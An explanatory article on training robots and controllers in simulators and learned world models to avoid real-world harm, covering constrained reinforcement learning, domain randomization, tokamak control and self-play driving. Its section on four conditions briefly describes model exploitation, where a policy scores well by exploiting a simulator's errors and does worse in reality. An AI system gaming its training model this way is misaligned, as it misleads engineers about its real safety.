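# Moving dangerous trial and error into simulators and learned world models

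## Why dangerous trial and error is moved into simulation

In simulated exploration, a reinforcement learning program makes its early mistakes in a computer model of the world instead of in the world itself. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) tries actions, receives a numerical score for the results, and shifts toward actions that score well. Engineers use simulated exploration where a bad action can break equipment or hurt someone, as with walking robots and self-driving cars. The agent practises in a simulator or in a predictive model learned from recorded data. The real machine runs only the finished policy, which is the rule for choosing actions from what the agent observes.

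### Falls that a robot survives, and falls that it does not

A robot can learn to walk without a simulator. Ha, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Walk in the Real World with Minimal Human Effort*, trained Minitaur, a four-legged robot that weighs about 7 kg and is 60 cm long, entirely on real floors. Its neural networks started from random weights, and it usually needed 10 to 20 attempts before it could move even a centimetre in the right direction. After an hour and a half, it could walk forward and backward on flat ground. When it fell, a hand-written routine stood it up again, which took more than 12 seconds, longer than the failed attempt itself.

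Those falls mostly took up time, but Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, who had trained the same type of robot earlier, warned in *Learning to Walk via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) that falls quickly damage the hardware. Ha and colleagues used a physics simulator, where they could repeat the training many times without breaking anything, to compare how often the robot falls under different learning methods. With the standard method, it fell over 100 times before it learned a working gait. With a version that limits how far the torso may tilt, it fell about 40 times.

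Forty falls are tolerable for a small robot that can get up, and they can be tolerable for a light two-legged robot too. *Berkeley Humanoid* (2024) reports 38 falls on surfaces that included concrete pavement and unpaved roads, and the only damage was two failures from loose screws and glue. The researchers usually had the robot running again within 3 to 5 seconds.

A single uncontrolled fall by a humanoid of 30 to 80 kg can destroy its sensors, damage its motors beyond repair and disable the whole system, according to *SafeFall* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2025). In *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards*, Prather and Keller (2025) put the average weight of current humanoids at 66 kg and warn that a collapsing one could also trap a pet, a toddler or an elderly person. However, manufacturers told the Wall Street Journal in 2026 that they knew of nobody whom a humanoid had seriously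 hurt or killed, according to humanoid.guide's *Humanoid safety risks draw scrutiny as robots get heavier*.

The number of mistakes matters less than whether the robot can try again. A fall that ends in a reset sets training back 12 seconds. No later learning can undo a fall that destroys the robot or injures a child, and an agent that needs 40 such falls to learn is useless. Meng and colleagues faced an extreme version of this problem because they wanted a humanoid to learn how to fall with the least damage, which required many falls. They generated 81,920 falling sequences and trained the protective policy in simulation, then tested it on a real Unitree G1 humanoid.

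Some methods make real-world practice safer. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion* (2022), a recovery policy took over when a four-legged robot was about to lose its balance. The robot learned two new gaits without falling, one from 45 minutes of real practice and the other from 29. It still fell a few times on a harder task, balancing on two legs, which it began with a policy from simulation. *Robot Trains Robot* (2025) describes a second robot that protects a small humanoid and resets it after failures, but that equipment cannot carry larger humanoids, whose falls are the most dangerous.

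### The learning problem, with a budget for harm

Minitaur can illustrate the small vocabulary of reinforcement learning. A state describes the situation at one moment, in this case the angles of the robot's joints, the tilt of its body, and how fast everything is moving. An action is what the agent does next. Minitaur's agent sets a target angle for each of eight motors about 50 times a second. The transition model gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. For a real robot, the transition model is the physics of the robot and floor, which the agent isn't given. The reward is a number that the agent receives at each step. Ha and colleagues rewarded Minitaur for moving in the desired direction and subtracted a little for jerky motor commands. A rollout is the sequence of states and actions produced by running a policy for a while.

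The agent learns by producing rollouts, estimating which actions led to higher total reward, and adjusting its policy to favour them. The total usually includes a discount factor, γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1. A reward that arrives *t* steps from now is multiplied by γ^*t*. The agent's effective horizon, roughly how many steps ahead it takes into account, is 1/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 that is 100 steps, or two seconds for a robot that acts 50 times a second. For that robot, a fall ten seconds away would count less than one percent as much as a fall now.

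Nothing described so far distinguishes harm from poor performance. A designer can subtract points for each dangerous moment, but has to decide how many. Ha and colleagues tried several penalty weights in simulation. With no penalty the robot fell constantly, and with a very large one it learned to walk badly. Finding a good weight takes many training runs, which on a real robot would risk the harm the penalty is meant to prevent.

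The usual remedy keeps two separate accounts. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* uses the example of a self-driving car, which should earn reward for getting from A to B quickly while its driving stays within traffic safety standards. Alongside the reward *r*, the designer defines a safety cost *c*, a number charged for harmful events, and a budget *d* that the expected total cost must not exceed. In the notation of *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the problem is then:

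$$\max_{\pi}\; J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d$$

$$J_R(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t)\Big], \qquad J_C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t\, c(s_t, a_t)\Big]$$

Here π is the policy, *s* and *a* are states and actions, and 𝔼 is the average over all rollouts the policy might produce. The goal is to maximize expected reward while keeping expected cost at or below *d*.

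One common solution is to penalize the robot for breaking the limit and adjust the penalty automatically. Ha and colleagues used a variant that applies the limit at each step, so the torso should never pitch more than 15 degrees or roll more than 30. The algorithm raises the penalty while the robot tilts too much and lowers it when the tilt is within the limits, so nobody has to tune it by hand. This reduced the number of falls from over 100 to about 40.

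The budget limits only the average cost. If the cost is 1 for each destroyed robot and the budget is 0.01, a policy that destroys one robot in every hundred runs satisfies the formula (leaving discounting aside). The formula also applies only to the policy at the end of the search, so it doesn't limit the harm done during the search. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that both reward and cost must be judged under the true dynamics, which the agent does not know. In the real world, an agent that starts with no other information learns the cost of a harmful action by taking it and causing the harm.

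### Three sources of simulated experience

A physics simulator is a program, usually written from known mechanics, that computes the result of an action. For a walking robot, it needs the shape and mass of every part, the friction of the ground, the strength and delay of the motors, and a rule for what happens when surfaces touch. Contact is hard to simulate accurately. In the simulator that Meng and colleagues used, the simplified shapes of neighbouring body parts overlapped slightly, so the program computed enormous contact forces that no real robot would undergo. The researchers dropped those forces from the training signal and used the forces inside the joints instead.

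Builders often do not know the friction or motor delay exactly, so they can give each uncertain property a range and draw new values for each practice run. Training one policy across many such versions of the simulator is called domain randomization. To provoke realistic falls, Meng and colleagues drew joint stiffness and damping from 0.2 to 3 times their nominal values and delayed the control loop by up to 200 milliseconds. The method also requires builders to judge which properties vary and by how much.

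A world model is a transition model that a learning algorithm, often a neural network, extracts from recorded sequences of sensor readings and the agent's actions, so it needs no equations. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes such a model as compressing the history so far into an internal state, then predicting the next internal state for any proposed action, along with quantities such as the reward, the safety cost and whether the episode ends. An agent can chain these predictions into rollouts and improve its policy on them, which is called training in imagination. Producing the recorded data still requires a person or machine to act in the real world.

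Simulators and world models overlap in practice, since some simulators contain learned parts. According to Wang and colleagues, the important difference is what a user has to take on trust. A physics simulator may come with explicit statements of when its equations hold. The user of a learned model has to trust that the data covered the relevant situations and that the model generalizes correctly to the rest.

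### The argument for simulated exploration

An agent learning by trial and error has to try a harmful action to find out that it is harmful. In a simulator, the attempt only takes some computing time. The simulated harm still enters the agent's estimates as a large penalty or a low reward, so training steers the policy away from the action. If the simulator is enough like reality, the trained policy avoids the same harm in the real world without anyone having suffered it during training.

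Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, give two reasons for training in simulation: real-world trial and error can be dangerous, and simulated experience is often orders of magnitude cheaper and faster to collect. *Survey on safe robot control via learning* (2025) similarly cites unsafe exploration and the large amount of experience that learning methods need. Many teams would train in simulation for the speed alone, so the popularity of the practice is poor evidence of how much harm it prevents.

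Tangri and Calliess also note that the agent solves the constrained problem above using the simulator's transition model instead of the real one. A policy can therefore stay within budget in simulation but exceed it in reality. The difference between behavior in the simulator or world model and behavior in reality is called the sim-to-real gap, which roboticists also call the reality gap.

Amodei and colleagues (2016) made an early and influential statement of the case in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a survey of how learning systems might cause accidents. They wrote that exploration is dangerous because it means taking actions whose consequences the agent does not understand well. The worst outcome in an Atari game is a low score, but a robot helicopter can fly into the ground, and some mistakes leave an agent in a state it cannot get out of. The common methods of the time did not try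 to avoid such mistakes. Some picked actions at random, and others assumed that anything untried was probably good. Amodei and colleagues thought that more sophisticated exploration could be even more dangerous, since an agent that carries out a coherent bad plan may do more damage than one that acts at random.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" discusses an alternative, which is to program responses to known dangers in advance. For example, a programmer can make a helicopter climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. This works when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them. According to the paper, probably no one could list every way that a system running a power grid might fail.

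*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) lists simulated exploration as one of six approaches, because the more exploration happens in simulation, the fewer the opportunities for catastrophe. It adds that "it will probably always be necessary to do some real-world exploration", since a simulator cannot perfectly capture many complex situations. It suggests that the agent learn about danger in simulation and then explore more conservatively in the real world. *Absolutist AI* (2023) describes training in a sandbox, a safe and isolated environment, as the most straightforward solution to the exploration problem, but notes that however well a system trains there, some risk of extremely harmful actions remains after deployment.

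### Four conditions

How much irreversible harm the strategy prevents depends on how far four conditions hold.

1. The model represents the hazard. A simulated humanoid that falls in an empty room learns to protect its own head and hands. If no version of the room ever contains a toddler, no rollout ever charges the policy for landing on one. A real danger that is missing from every version of the simulator or world model is an unmodelled hazard. Some omissions are matters of cost and difficulty: Ha and colleagues trained Minitaur on a real mattress and a real doormat partly because soft foam and small crevices are so hard to simulate.

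2. The predictions stay accurate for the policy that optimization produces. This asks for more than accuracy on average, or on the data that went into the model. Training searches through a great many behaviours for the ones that score best, and as Wang and colleagues point out, that search can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. When a policy scores well by relying on a model's errors and then does worse in reality, the name for it is model exploitation.

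3. Somebody or something notices in time when the agent leaves the situations that the model covered. Those situations make up the competence region, within which the simulator or world model was accurate enough for people to rely on the trained policy. Outside it, Amodei and colleagues warned, a learning system may perform badly and also wrongly assume that it is performing well. Their example was a cleaning robot that has never seen a pet and tries to wash one with soap. "In time" can mean very little time. Meng and colleagues trained their fall detector to recognize the last 100 milliseconds before impact, and the protective policy has to do its work in whatever remains. Noticing also helps only if there is something safe to do next, such as handing over to a fallback controller, a simpler controller that engineers already trust.

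4. Simulated actions have no real effects. For a robot that exists only as numbers in a physics program this is trivially true. It takes more care when the practice environment has connections to the outside. A software agent that rehearses on a copy of a company's email system is exploring safely only if the copy cannot send email.

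## Training in physics simulators

A robot physics simulator repeats a short loop. It takes a command, calculates the forces, moves everything a little, and outputs what the sensors would read. *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues, 2021) gives the settings of the loop used to train ANYmal, a four-legged robot, to cross slopes, stairs and scattered obstacles.

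### One step of the simulation

ANYmal's policy runs fifty times a second. It takes as input the robot's speed and tilt, the angle and speed of each joint, its own previous action, and the height of the ground at 108 points around the body, and it outputs a target angle for each joint. A motor model converts those targets into torques, the turning forces at the joints.

Next, the physics engine looks for contacts. Where a foot meets a stair, it computes a force that keeps the two from passing through each other and a friction force that resists sliding. This takes a large share of the computing time, so Rudin and colleagues let only the feet, shanks, knees and main body touch anything. The engine then adds up the forces and advances the motion by a small time step Δt. In simplified form:

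$$v_{t+1} = v_t + \Delta t\, M^{-1}\big(\tau + f_{\text{contact}} + f_{\text{gravity}}\big), \qquad q_{t+1} = q_t + \Delta t\, v_{t+1}$$

Here *q* stands for the positions and joint angles, *v* for their rates of change, *M* for the masses, τ for the motor torques and *f* for the other forces. Rudin and colleagues set the time step Δt to 0.005 seconds, so the engine takes four steps per policy decision.

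The program now has the robot's exact state, which no real sensor could supply, so it adds random errors to the readings before passing them to the policy. The researchers based the size of these errors on measurements from the real robot. For example, a joint angle can be off by up to 0.01 radians, and the height of the ground by up to 10 cm.

Then the program computes the reward. A designer with a separate safety budget would also record the cost *c* at this point, but Rudin and colleagues used a single reward with nine terms. The penalty for knocking a knee against a stair is a thousandth of the reward for exactly matching the commanded speed in the same time step.

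A fall reduces the robot's total reward much more. If the main body touches the ground, the program ends the attempt and returns the robot to a starting point. The robot loses all the reward it would have earned by walking on, so the learning algorithm gives low ratings to states that lead to falls. The program also resets robots that are still walking after 20 seconds. To avoid treating these time-outs as falls, the algorithm adds an estimate of the reward the robot would have earned if it had continued. This correction raised the total reward by roughly 10 to 20 percent.

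### Four thousand robots at once

Rudin and colleagues simulated 4,096 robots in parallel on one graphics processor. After every 24 decisions per robot, the learning algorithm used all 98,304 results to adjust the single policy that the robots shared. After 1,500 of these updates, which took under 20 minutes, the policy could handle uneven ground. Each robot had moved for 12 simulated minutes, which added up to about 34 days of experience across all of them. An earlier learned policy for similar terrain had needed 120 hours of training. Rudin and colleagues also trained a policy for flat ground in under four minutes.

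The program matched the difficulty to each robot's progress. A robot that walked off its patch of terrain started the next attempt on a harder one, and a robot that covered less than half the required distance moved down a level. Stair heights rose from 5 to 20 cm across the levels. The early crashes did no harm beyond slowing the simulation, which ran about half as fast in the first minutes as at the end, partly because falling robots cause more contacts and resets.

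Adding robots eventually stops helping. With more robots and the same size pool of results, each robot contributes a shorter stretch of motion, and the algorithm struggled to learn from stretches shorter than about half a second. The best compromise was 2,048 to 4,096 robots.

The real ANYmal then ran the finished policy, with no further learning and no safety filter on its commands. It went up and down stairs, but it was less reliable than in simulation because the ground map it built from laser scans was often wrong. These problems arose mainly at high speed, so the researchers capped the speed at 0.6 metres per second. The paper shows that a policy trained in simulation can control a real robot, but it gives no count of real trials or falls from which to work out a failure rate.

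### Where the simulator and the machine differ

Contact, like a bad ground map, contributes to the sim-to-real gap, because the force on a foot depends on properties that are hard to observe. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physical AI* that a camera image can show an object's shape but leave its mass, its friction and whether it is touching something uncertain. Rudin and colleagues gave each simulated robot its own friction value between 0.5 and 1.25 instead of trying to guess the friction of every floor. This is a simple case of domain randomization.

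Motors are hard to simulate because they respond late and imperfectly. ANYmal's motors drive the joints through springs, so the torque at a joint depends on recent motion as well as the latest command. Flexible parts such as cables and packaging are also hard to simulate, because most robot simulators treat each part as a rigid solid.

Fluids have no fixed parts for a program to track, so simulators often simplify them heavily. In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) simulated a plasma, a gas so hot that it conducts electricity and responds to magnets. Their program assumes that magnetic force balances pressure throughout the plasma at every moment, and it does not compute how heating changes the distribution of pressure and current.

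Sensors add noise and delay, and they update at different rates. The roboticist Rodney Brooks warned in 1992 that real sensors often return something completely different from what they are supposed to measure.

People are the hardest part to simulate because no equation predicts a pedestrian's next step. A simulator can replay recordings of people, but a recorded pedestrian doesn't react to the simulated car. It can also control the simulated people with simple rules, or with copies of the policy being trained, though these copies may behave unlike any human.

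### Fitting the simulator to measurements

Engineers reduce the physical errors through system identification, in which they measure the real machine and adjust the simulator's parameters until its output matches. Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey (1995) did this for Khepera, a two-wheeled robot less than 6 cm across, and tested how much the result depended on how accurately the noise was simulated. Their paper, *Noise and The Reality Gap*, is an early analysis of the reality gap.

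They started with equations from elementary physics and left the constants blank. For an infrared distance sensor, the program traces ten rays outward and adds up the light that comes back:

$$I = \sum_{i=1}^{10} \cos\theta_i \left(\frac{a}{d_i^2} + b\right)$$

Here θᵢ is the angle at which a ray leaves the sensor and *dᵢ* is the distance to the object it hits. The researchers fitted the curve to real sensor readings, which gave *a* = 3515.0 and *b* = −91.4. They fitted the wheel model the same way. The three constants that best reproduced the real robot's movement were the ones its own speed controller uses, a good sign that the model had the right form.

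The researchers then used artificial evolution, which repeatedly copies, mutates and selects neural networks, to produce controllers for two tasks: avoiding obstacles and driving toward a lamp. They ran it five times at each of three simulated noise levels: none, the level they had measured, and double that level. Then they loaded the controllers onto the real robot and scored how closely its behaviour matched the simulation, out of 10. Controllers evolved with the measured noise level averaged 8.0 and 7.8 on the two tasks. The averages for the other two levels were between 5.4 and 6.8.

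The failures are more informative than the scores, which were the researchers' own judgments of a few runs. In a simulator without noise, one controller learned to circle the arena by turning exactly 90 degrees each time. The real robot never turned by exactly 90 degrees, so it drifted off the circuit and hit objects on its blind side. Adding too much noise as a precaution can also cause failures, because a policy can learn to rely on the noise. One lamp-seeking controller drove forward only when random errors pushed both of its light sensors over a threshold at once. The real robot's sensors were steadier, so it jittered from side to side and sometimes backed into the wall.

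Khepera was unusually easy to model, and Jakobi and colleagues thought their method would quickly become less feasible as a robot's interactions with its surroundings grew more complex.

A physics simulator can include a neural network for parts that nobody can describe with a good equation. Rudin and colleagues did this for ANYmal's motors. Their network predicts torque from the commanded joint position and the current measurements, along with a memory of recent ones. The rest of the simulator uses ordinary mechanics. Such a model is specific to one type of motor, so the researchers had to remove it when they trained a different robot, the Unitree A1.

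### Controlling a fusion plasma

Degrave and colleagues, from DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center, used system identification on a tokamak, a ring-shaped vessel that holds a plasma in place with magnetic fields for research on fusion power. Random practice on the real machine would be reckless, because the plasma can collapse suddenly if the controller loses control of it. This collapse, called a disruption, can damage the vessel. The researchers wanted one neural network to set the voltages of all 19 control coils 10,000 times a second.

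The researchers ran 5,000 copies of a plasma simulator in parallel, and training usually took one to three days. They used data from the real machine to model sensor delays and noise, and power supply delays and offsets. They also varied the plasma's resistance and pressure within ranges found in past experiments. An episode ended with a large penalty if the policy broke an operating limit, such as the maximum coil current, or entered a region where the researchers knew the simulator was inaccurate. The penalty for entering these regions taught the policy to avoid states where its training would have been useless, but it covers only the inaccuracies that the researchers knew about.

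The real trials took place on TCV, a research tokamak in Switzerland. In each trial, a conventional controller formed the plasma and then handed control to the learned policy, which had no further training. In a basic test lasting about a second, the policy kept the plasma current within 0.62 kiloamperes of its target on average, against a goal of 5 kiloamperes, and the shape within 0.75 cm, against a goal of 2 cm. It also held a tall, narrow plasma that is naturally unstable. A vertical error in that plasma grows nearly threefold in 0.7 milliseconds, during which the policy can make about seven decisions.

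When the current in a coil changed direction and the controller set too little voltage, a hardware fault could leave the power supply stuck, delivering no current for a while. Because the researchers knew about this fault, they could add a separate objective that discouraged currents near zero, and the policy learned to raise the voltage as the current crossed zero.

The random trial and error, including the simulated equivalents of disruptions, happened in the simulator. Training still relied on real experience, because past TCV experiments, run with conventional controllers, supplied the starting states and parameter ranges. The paper gives no failure rate for the real trials. Degrave and colleagues state that their policies are not guaranteed to avoid disruptions. They recommend a protective layer, such as a simpler fallback controller, for tokamaks that cannot tolerate disruptions.

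### Learning to drive by self-play

Other road users are harder to simulate accurately than a car's mechanics. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) used self-play, in which an agent trains against copies of itself. One neural network controlled every car, truck, cyclist and pedestrian in Gigaflow, a simulator built at Apple. Randomly chosen reward weights made some drivers cautious and others willing to run red lights, and no driver could observe another's weights. Gigaflow also blinded up to 5 percent of agents to other vehicles at times, and caused up to 10 percent to brake sharply at random.

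Gigaflow ran 38,400 simulated worlds at once, each with up to 150 vehicles. The driving policy covered 1.6 billion km in under 10 days on eight graphics processors, and all the crashes happened in software. The simulator represents vehicles as rectangles and detects when two of them collide, but it does not simulate the effects of the impact. The policy receives a penalty for the collision, and a larger one at high speed, but it learns nothing about injuries.

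The researchers then tested the policy in three other simulators, where it beat the best previous systems. On the nuPlan benchmark, it had 15 collisions in 1,118 scenarios. The researchers reviewed each collision and attributed nine to faulty starting positions or sensor noise, four to pedestrians who walked into the car without reacting to it, and two to other vehicles that ran red lights. On Waymax, the policy had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios, and they judged it to be at fault in five. In both benchmarks, a simple car-following formula controlled the other cars, although the paper describes these tests as driving among human drivers. Recordings of human drivers supplied only the other cars' starting positions and, in Waymax, the paths they followed.

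In Gigaflow itself, the trained policy averaged more than 3 million km between incidents. For reference, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues cite an American average of about 829,000 km per police-reported crash. The two numbers are hardly comparable, because for this test the researchers reduced the random disturbances and set every road user to put safety first, which is impossible in a real city.

The policy also became so good that rare software bugs caused most of its remaining crashes. Some cars were counted as off the road only because the map had a gap of less than a millimetre between two lanes. The team repeatedly watched videos of the incidents, fixed the bugs and trained again.

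The project included no real driving. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues write that nobody can make claims about real roads until the policy has been transferred from simulation to reality, and that they largely left out perception, the task of recognizing objects from camera images and other sensor data. Every collision therefore happened in simulation, but the project offers no evidence yet about how many collisions this would prevent on a road.

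Later work gives reasons for caution. *SHRED* (2026) notes that Gigaflow uses the same vehicle-style motion model for all road users, so simulated pedestrians move like very small cars. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes an attempt to work toward Gigaflow's results with different software and a modified training process, with the eventual aim of driving in Tartu, Estonia. The resulting policies did not reach Gigaflow's performance.

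Agents that practise only with each other can also settle on conventions that work well among themselves but that people don't share, and more kilometres of self-play may not fix this. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, call such conventions "effective but alien" and propose mixing in a little human driving data. However, Gigaflow's policy scored better on a test of human-like driving than several systems trained on human data, so the problem may vary with the training setup, and only driving among real people can show how serious it is.

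### Rebuilding real places in simulation

Gigaflow's eight road maps were synthetic. Some developers now build simulations from recordings of real places, a method called real-to-sim reconstruction. World Labs, which builds generative world models, described its method in *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (July 2026), after acquiring the robot simulation company SceniX. World Labs says its engineers record the robot, its sensors, the surroundings, the objects and demonstrations of the task. Their software rebuilds these as an interactive scene and generates thousands of variations with different clutter, lighting, physics and camera positions.

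Cameras can supply an object's shape and appearance but not its weight or friction, so someone has to measure or estimate these properties, or infer them from how the object moves. Gao and colleagues note that even a small push can reveal how an object responds to force. World Labs acknowledges that shape, weight and friction may remain uncertain, that cameras and robots can differ from their specifications, and that simple models cannot fully capture how cables, packaging and tools deform.

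The company checks a reconstruction by playing the same sequence of actions in the simulation and on the real robot. In its example, two robot arms pack a box, and the company reports that the motion and outcomes matched closely. This is a demanding test because the arms follow the sequence without correcting themselves, so small errors can build up. However, it tests the simulator on only that sequence, and a policy later trained in the simulator will try many others.

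World Labs claims that its robots learned complex handling tasks with "zero real-world training data" and then worked reliably for hours. The phrase could mislead because the recordings and demonstrations behind each scene come from the real world. Hours of operation also don't establish a failure rate without the number of attempts and human interventions.

The accidents that this kind of training moves into simulation are mostly small. Gao and colleagues mention damaged objects and robots stuck in positions from which they cannot continue. Recording the task and running the finished policy still involve real trials. World Labs also says its simulations predict which policies will do badly on real hardware, but checking this requires running some of the bad policies on a real robot.

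Realistic scenes also slow simulators down. *Pictura* (Yin et al., 2026) reports that driving simulators that render camera views from reconstructed scenes cannot run nearly as many worlds at once as self-play requires. For now, developers who want billions of kilometres of practice have to use worlds made of simple shapes, because faithful copies of real streets allow far less practice.

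## Domain randomization

Measurements narrow the gap between a simulator and the real machine, but a robot will walk on floors nobody has measured. With domain randomization, engineers train the policy in many versions of the simulator instead of looking for a single correct one. They hope that at least one version is close enough to reality.

### The algorithm

The basic version has four steps:

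1. The engineers list the uncertain properties, such as friction, mass and motor delay, and choose a range for each.
2. At the start of each rollout, the program draws a value for every property. Together the values define one simulator, which usually stays fixed until the rollout ends.
3. The policy acts in that simulator without receiving the drawn values.
4. The learning algorithm adjusts the policy on rollouts from many such simulators, and the program goes back to step 2.

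If ξ (xi) stands for the drawn values and ρ for the distribution they come from, the objective is:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \rho}\big[J_R(\pi;\xi)\big]$$

Here *J_R*(π; ξ) is the expected reward of policy π in simulator ξ. *Sim-to-Real Powertrain Vibration Control via Model-Based Assisted Domain-Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that this objective scores a policy by its average reward over the whole family of simulators, not by its reward in any single one.

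A well-known example comes from OpenAI. Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, trained a five-fingered robot hand to turn a block to a requested orientation. Their ranges included these:

| Property | Range, relative to the simulator's standard value |
|---|---|
| Size of the block | 0.95 to 1.05 |
| Masses of the block and the hand's parts | 0.5 to 1.5 |
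| Surface friction | 0.7 to 1.3 |
| Damping in the joints | 0.3 to 3.0 |
| Motor force gain | 0.75 to 1.5 |

They also delayed the motor commands, added noise to the sensor readings and gave the block small random pushes.

Drawing each value separately can produce impossible physics, such as sliding friction that exceeds static friction. The standard routine used in *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026) draws the two independently, then lowers the sliding value whenever it is higher.

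### Ten floors and one budget

Because the objective averages over simulator settings, a policy can meet its safety budget and still be unsafe in some of them. Suppose a simulator draws each of ten floor frictions equally often, and the safety budget is 2. A walking policy has a cost of 0 on nine of the floors, but it falls on the slipperiest one, where its cost is 10. Its average cost is 1, which is within the budget.

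The average cost is (9 × 0 + 10) / 10 = 1, so the policy passes. But its cost on the slippery floor is 10, five times the budget. If the robot's workplace has that floor, the policy will exceed the budget there despite passing on average.

One floor in this example could have a cost as high as 20 without pushing the average over the budget. Adding more safe floors makes the problem even harder to see. With 99 safe floors and one slippery one, the average falls to 0.1, but the robot is no safer on the slippery floor.

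Engineers can instead require the policy to stay within the budget on every floor, including the worst one. Han and Feng (2026) note in *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* that worst-case methods of this kind can make policies overly cautious and reduce performance, while plain domain randomization gives no explicit safety guarantee. Other methods, such as SPiDR, add a penalty where the outcome of an action is uncertain.

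### From random pictures to random physics

Domain randomization first became known for varying what a simulated camera sees. According to the survey *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026), Tobin and colleagues introduced this visual version in 2017. They trained an object detector only on synthetic images with random textures, lighting and camera positions. It located real objects to about 1.5 cm, accurately enough for a robot to grasp them. When colours and shadows change at random, a network can't rely on them and has to use more stable cues such as shape.

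In a later OpenAI project, *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) trained networks with and without randomization to estimate the orientation of a Rubik's cube from camera images. Randomization raised the error on simulated images from about 4 degrees to 6.5, but cut the error on real images from about 129 degrees to 7.8.

More recent work suggests that geometry matters more than colour. In tests on real robot arms, *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026) found the largest gains from varying camera position and table height. Varying only the background or lighting helped less, and varying everything together worked best.

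Randomizing images does not help when the simulator has the wrong friction or a motor responds late. In 2018, Peng and colleagues applied randomization to dynamics, the physical properties that determine how things move. Gao and colleagues cite the papers by Tobin and Peng as early examples of a technique that now underlies much of the transfer from simulation to reality.

The robot hand performed much worse without randomized physics in training. Andrychowicz and colleagues ran ten trials per policy on the real hand and counted how many times in a row it turned the block correctly, up to a maximum of 50. The median was 13 with all the randomization, 2 without randomized physics, and 0 with no randomization. The fully randomized policy had a median of 50 in simulation, so much of the gap between simulation and reality remained.

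### How a policy with memory adapts

Friction usually stays the same throughout a rollout, so a robot's early movements help predict its later ones. If a foot slides further than usual after a push, the floor is probably slippery. A policy with memory can respond by taking shorter steps. A policy that uses only the current sensor readings has to behave the same way on every floor that produces those readings.

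Han and Feng show that such a compromise always sacrifices some performance. Suppose action A is better by δ on a dry floor, action B is better by δ on a wet floor, and the policy receives identical inputs on both. If the policy chooses A with probability *p*, it loses (1 − *p*)δ on the dry floor and *p*δ on the wet one. These losses add up to δ, so at least one is δ/2 or more, no matter how long the policy trains. The same problem affects safety when each floor has a different safe action.

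OpenAI's robot hand used an LSTM, a neural network with memory that carries a set of numbers forward from one step to the next. On the real hand, the policy with memory had a median of 13 rotations, and two versions without it had medians of 3.5 and 3. The researchers ran these tests at different times on a robot that kept breaking and being repaired, so the exact difference is uncertain. They also found that the network stored information about the block's size, although they had not trained it to do so. After five seconds of simulated handling, the numbers in memory were enough to predict whether the block was larger or smaller than average in 80 percent of cases.

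Akkaya and colleagues looked at this more closely in 10,000 simulated trials in which the hand repeatedly flipped a Rubik's cube. The first flip took about 1.6 seconds longer than later ones, which settled at about 4 seconds each. When the researchers erased the memory partway through, the next flip was slow again. When they changed the physics without erasing the memory, failures also became more common, probably because the policy's memory still reflected the old physics.

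The policy was also much more likely to fail in the first few flips than later. Adaptation through memory still involves a small amount of trial and error in the real world. For example, a walking robot's policy detects a slippery floor only after the robot slips. That's acceptable if the first slip is small, but if the robot falls down a staircase, the policy can't use the information in time.

### Widening the ranges automatically

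Choosing ranges manually also takes real-world trials. For the 2018 robot hand, the researchers spent months alternating between adjusting the simulator and testing on the robot, and the resulting ranges suited only that version of the hardware. When Akkaya and colleagues ran the old policy on their updated hand, its median dropped from 13 rotations to 2. A new policy they trained with the old ranges averaged 42.5 rotations in simulation but 2.7 in reality.

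Their alternative, automatic domain randomization, starts with one simulator calibrated to the real robot, so every range has zero width. From time to time, the program sets one property to the edge of its current range, draws the others from their ranges as usual, and tests the policy. If the average result over enough tests is above an upper threshold, the program moves that edge outward by a fixed step. If the average is below a lower threshold, it moves the edge back in. The policy therefore learns the task in one simulator before it faces harder variations. By the end of training, gravity ranged from 6 to 14 metres per second squared, compared with about 9.8 everywhere on Earth.

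After roughly equal training time, the policy trained with automatic ranges averaged 13.3 block rotations on the real hand, compared with 2.7 for the policy trained with manual ranges. A much longer run with even wider ranges averaged 32.

The researchers then gave the hand a Rubik's cube. An ordinary program worked out the moves, and the policy only had to carry them out. Each of the ten trials per policy asked for the same 43 moves, a full scramble, which is as hard as solving a scrambled cube. The results on the real hand were:

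| Ranges and training time | How the system sensed the cube's faces | Completed half the moves | Completed all the moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual, about two weeks | Sensors inside the cube | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic, about two weeks | Sensors inside the cube | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic, several months | Sensors inside the cube | 60% | 20% |
| Automatic, several months | Cameras only | 20% | 0% |

A 20 percent success rate means two successes in ten trials, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 3 to 56 percent. The best policy also had far more training than the manual one, about 13,000 years of simulated experience over several months, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of wider randomization ranges. The block experiment is better evidence of that effect.

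The hand kept working for at least several moves when the researchers put a rubber glove on it, tied some of its fingers together or poked the cube with a toy giraffe. They didn't measure how often it succeeded under these conditions.

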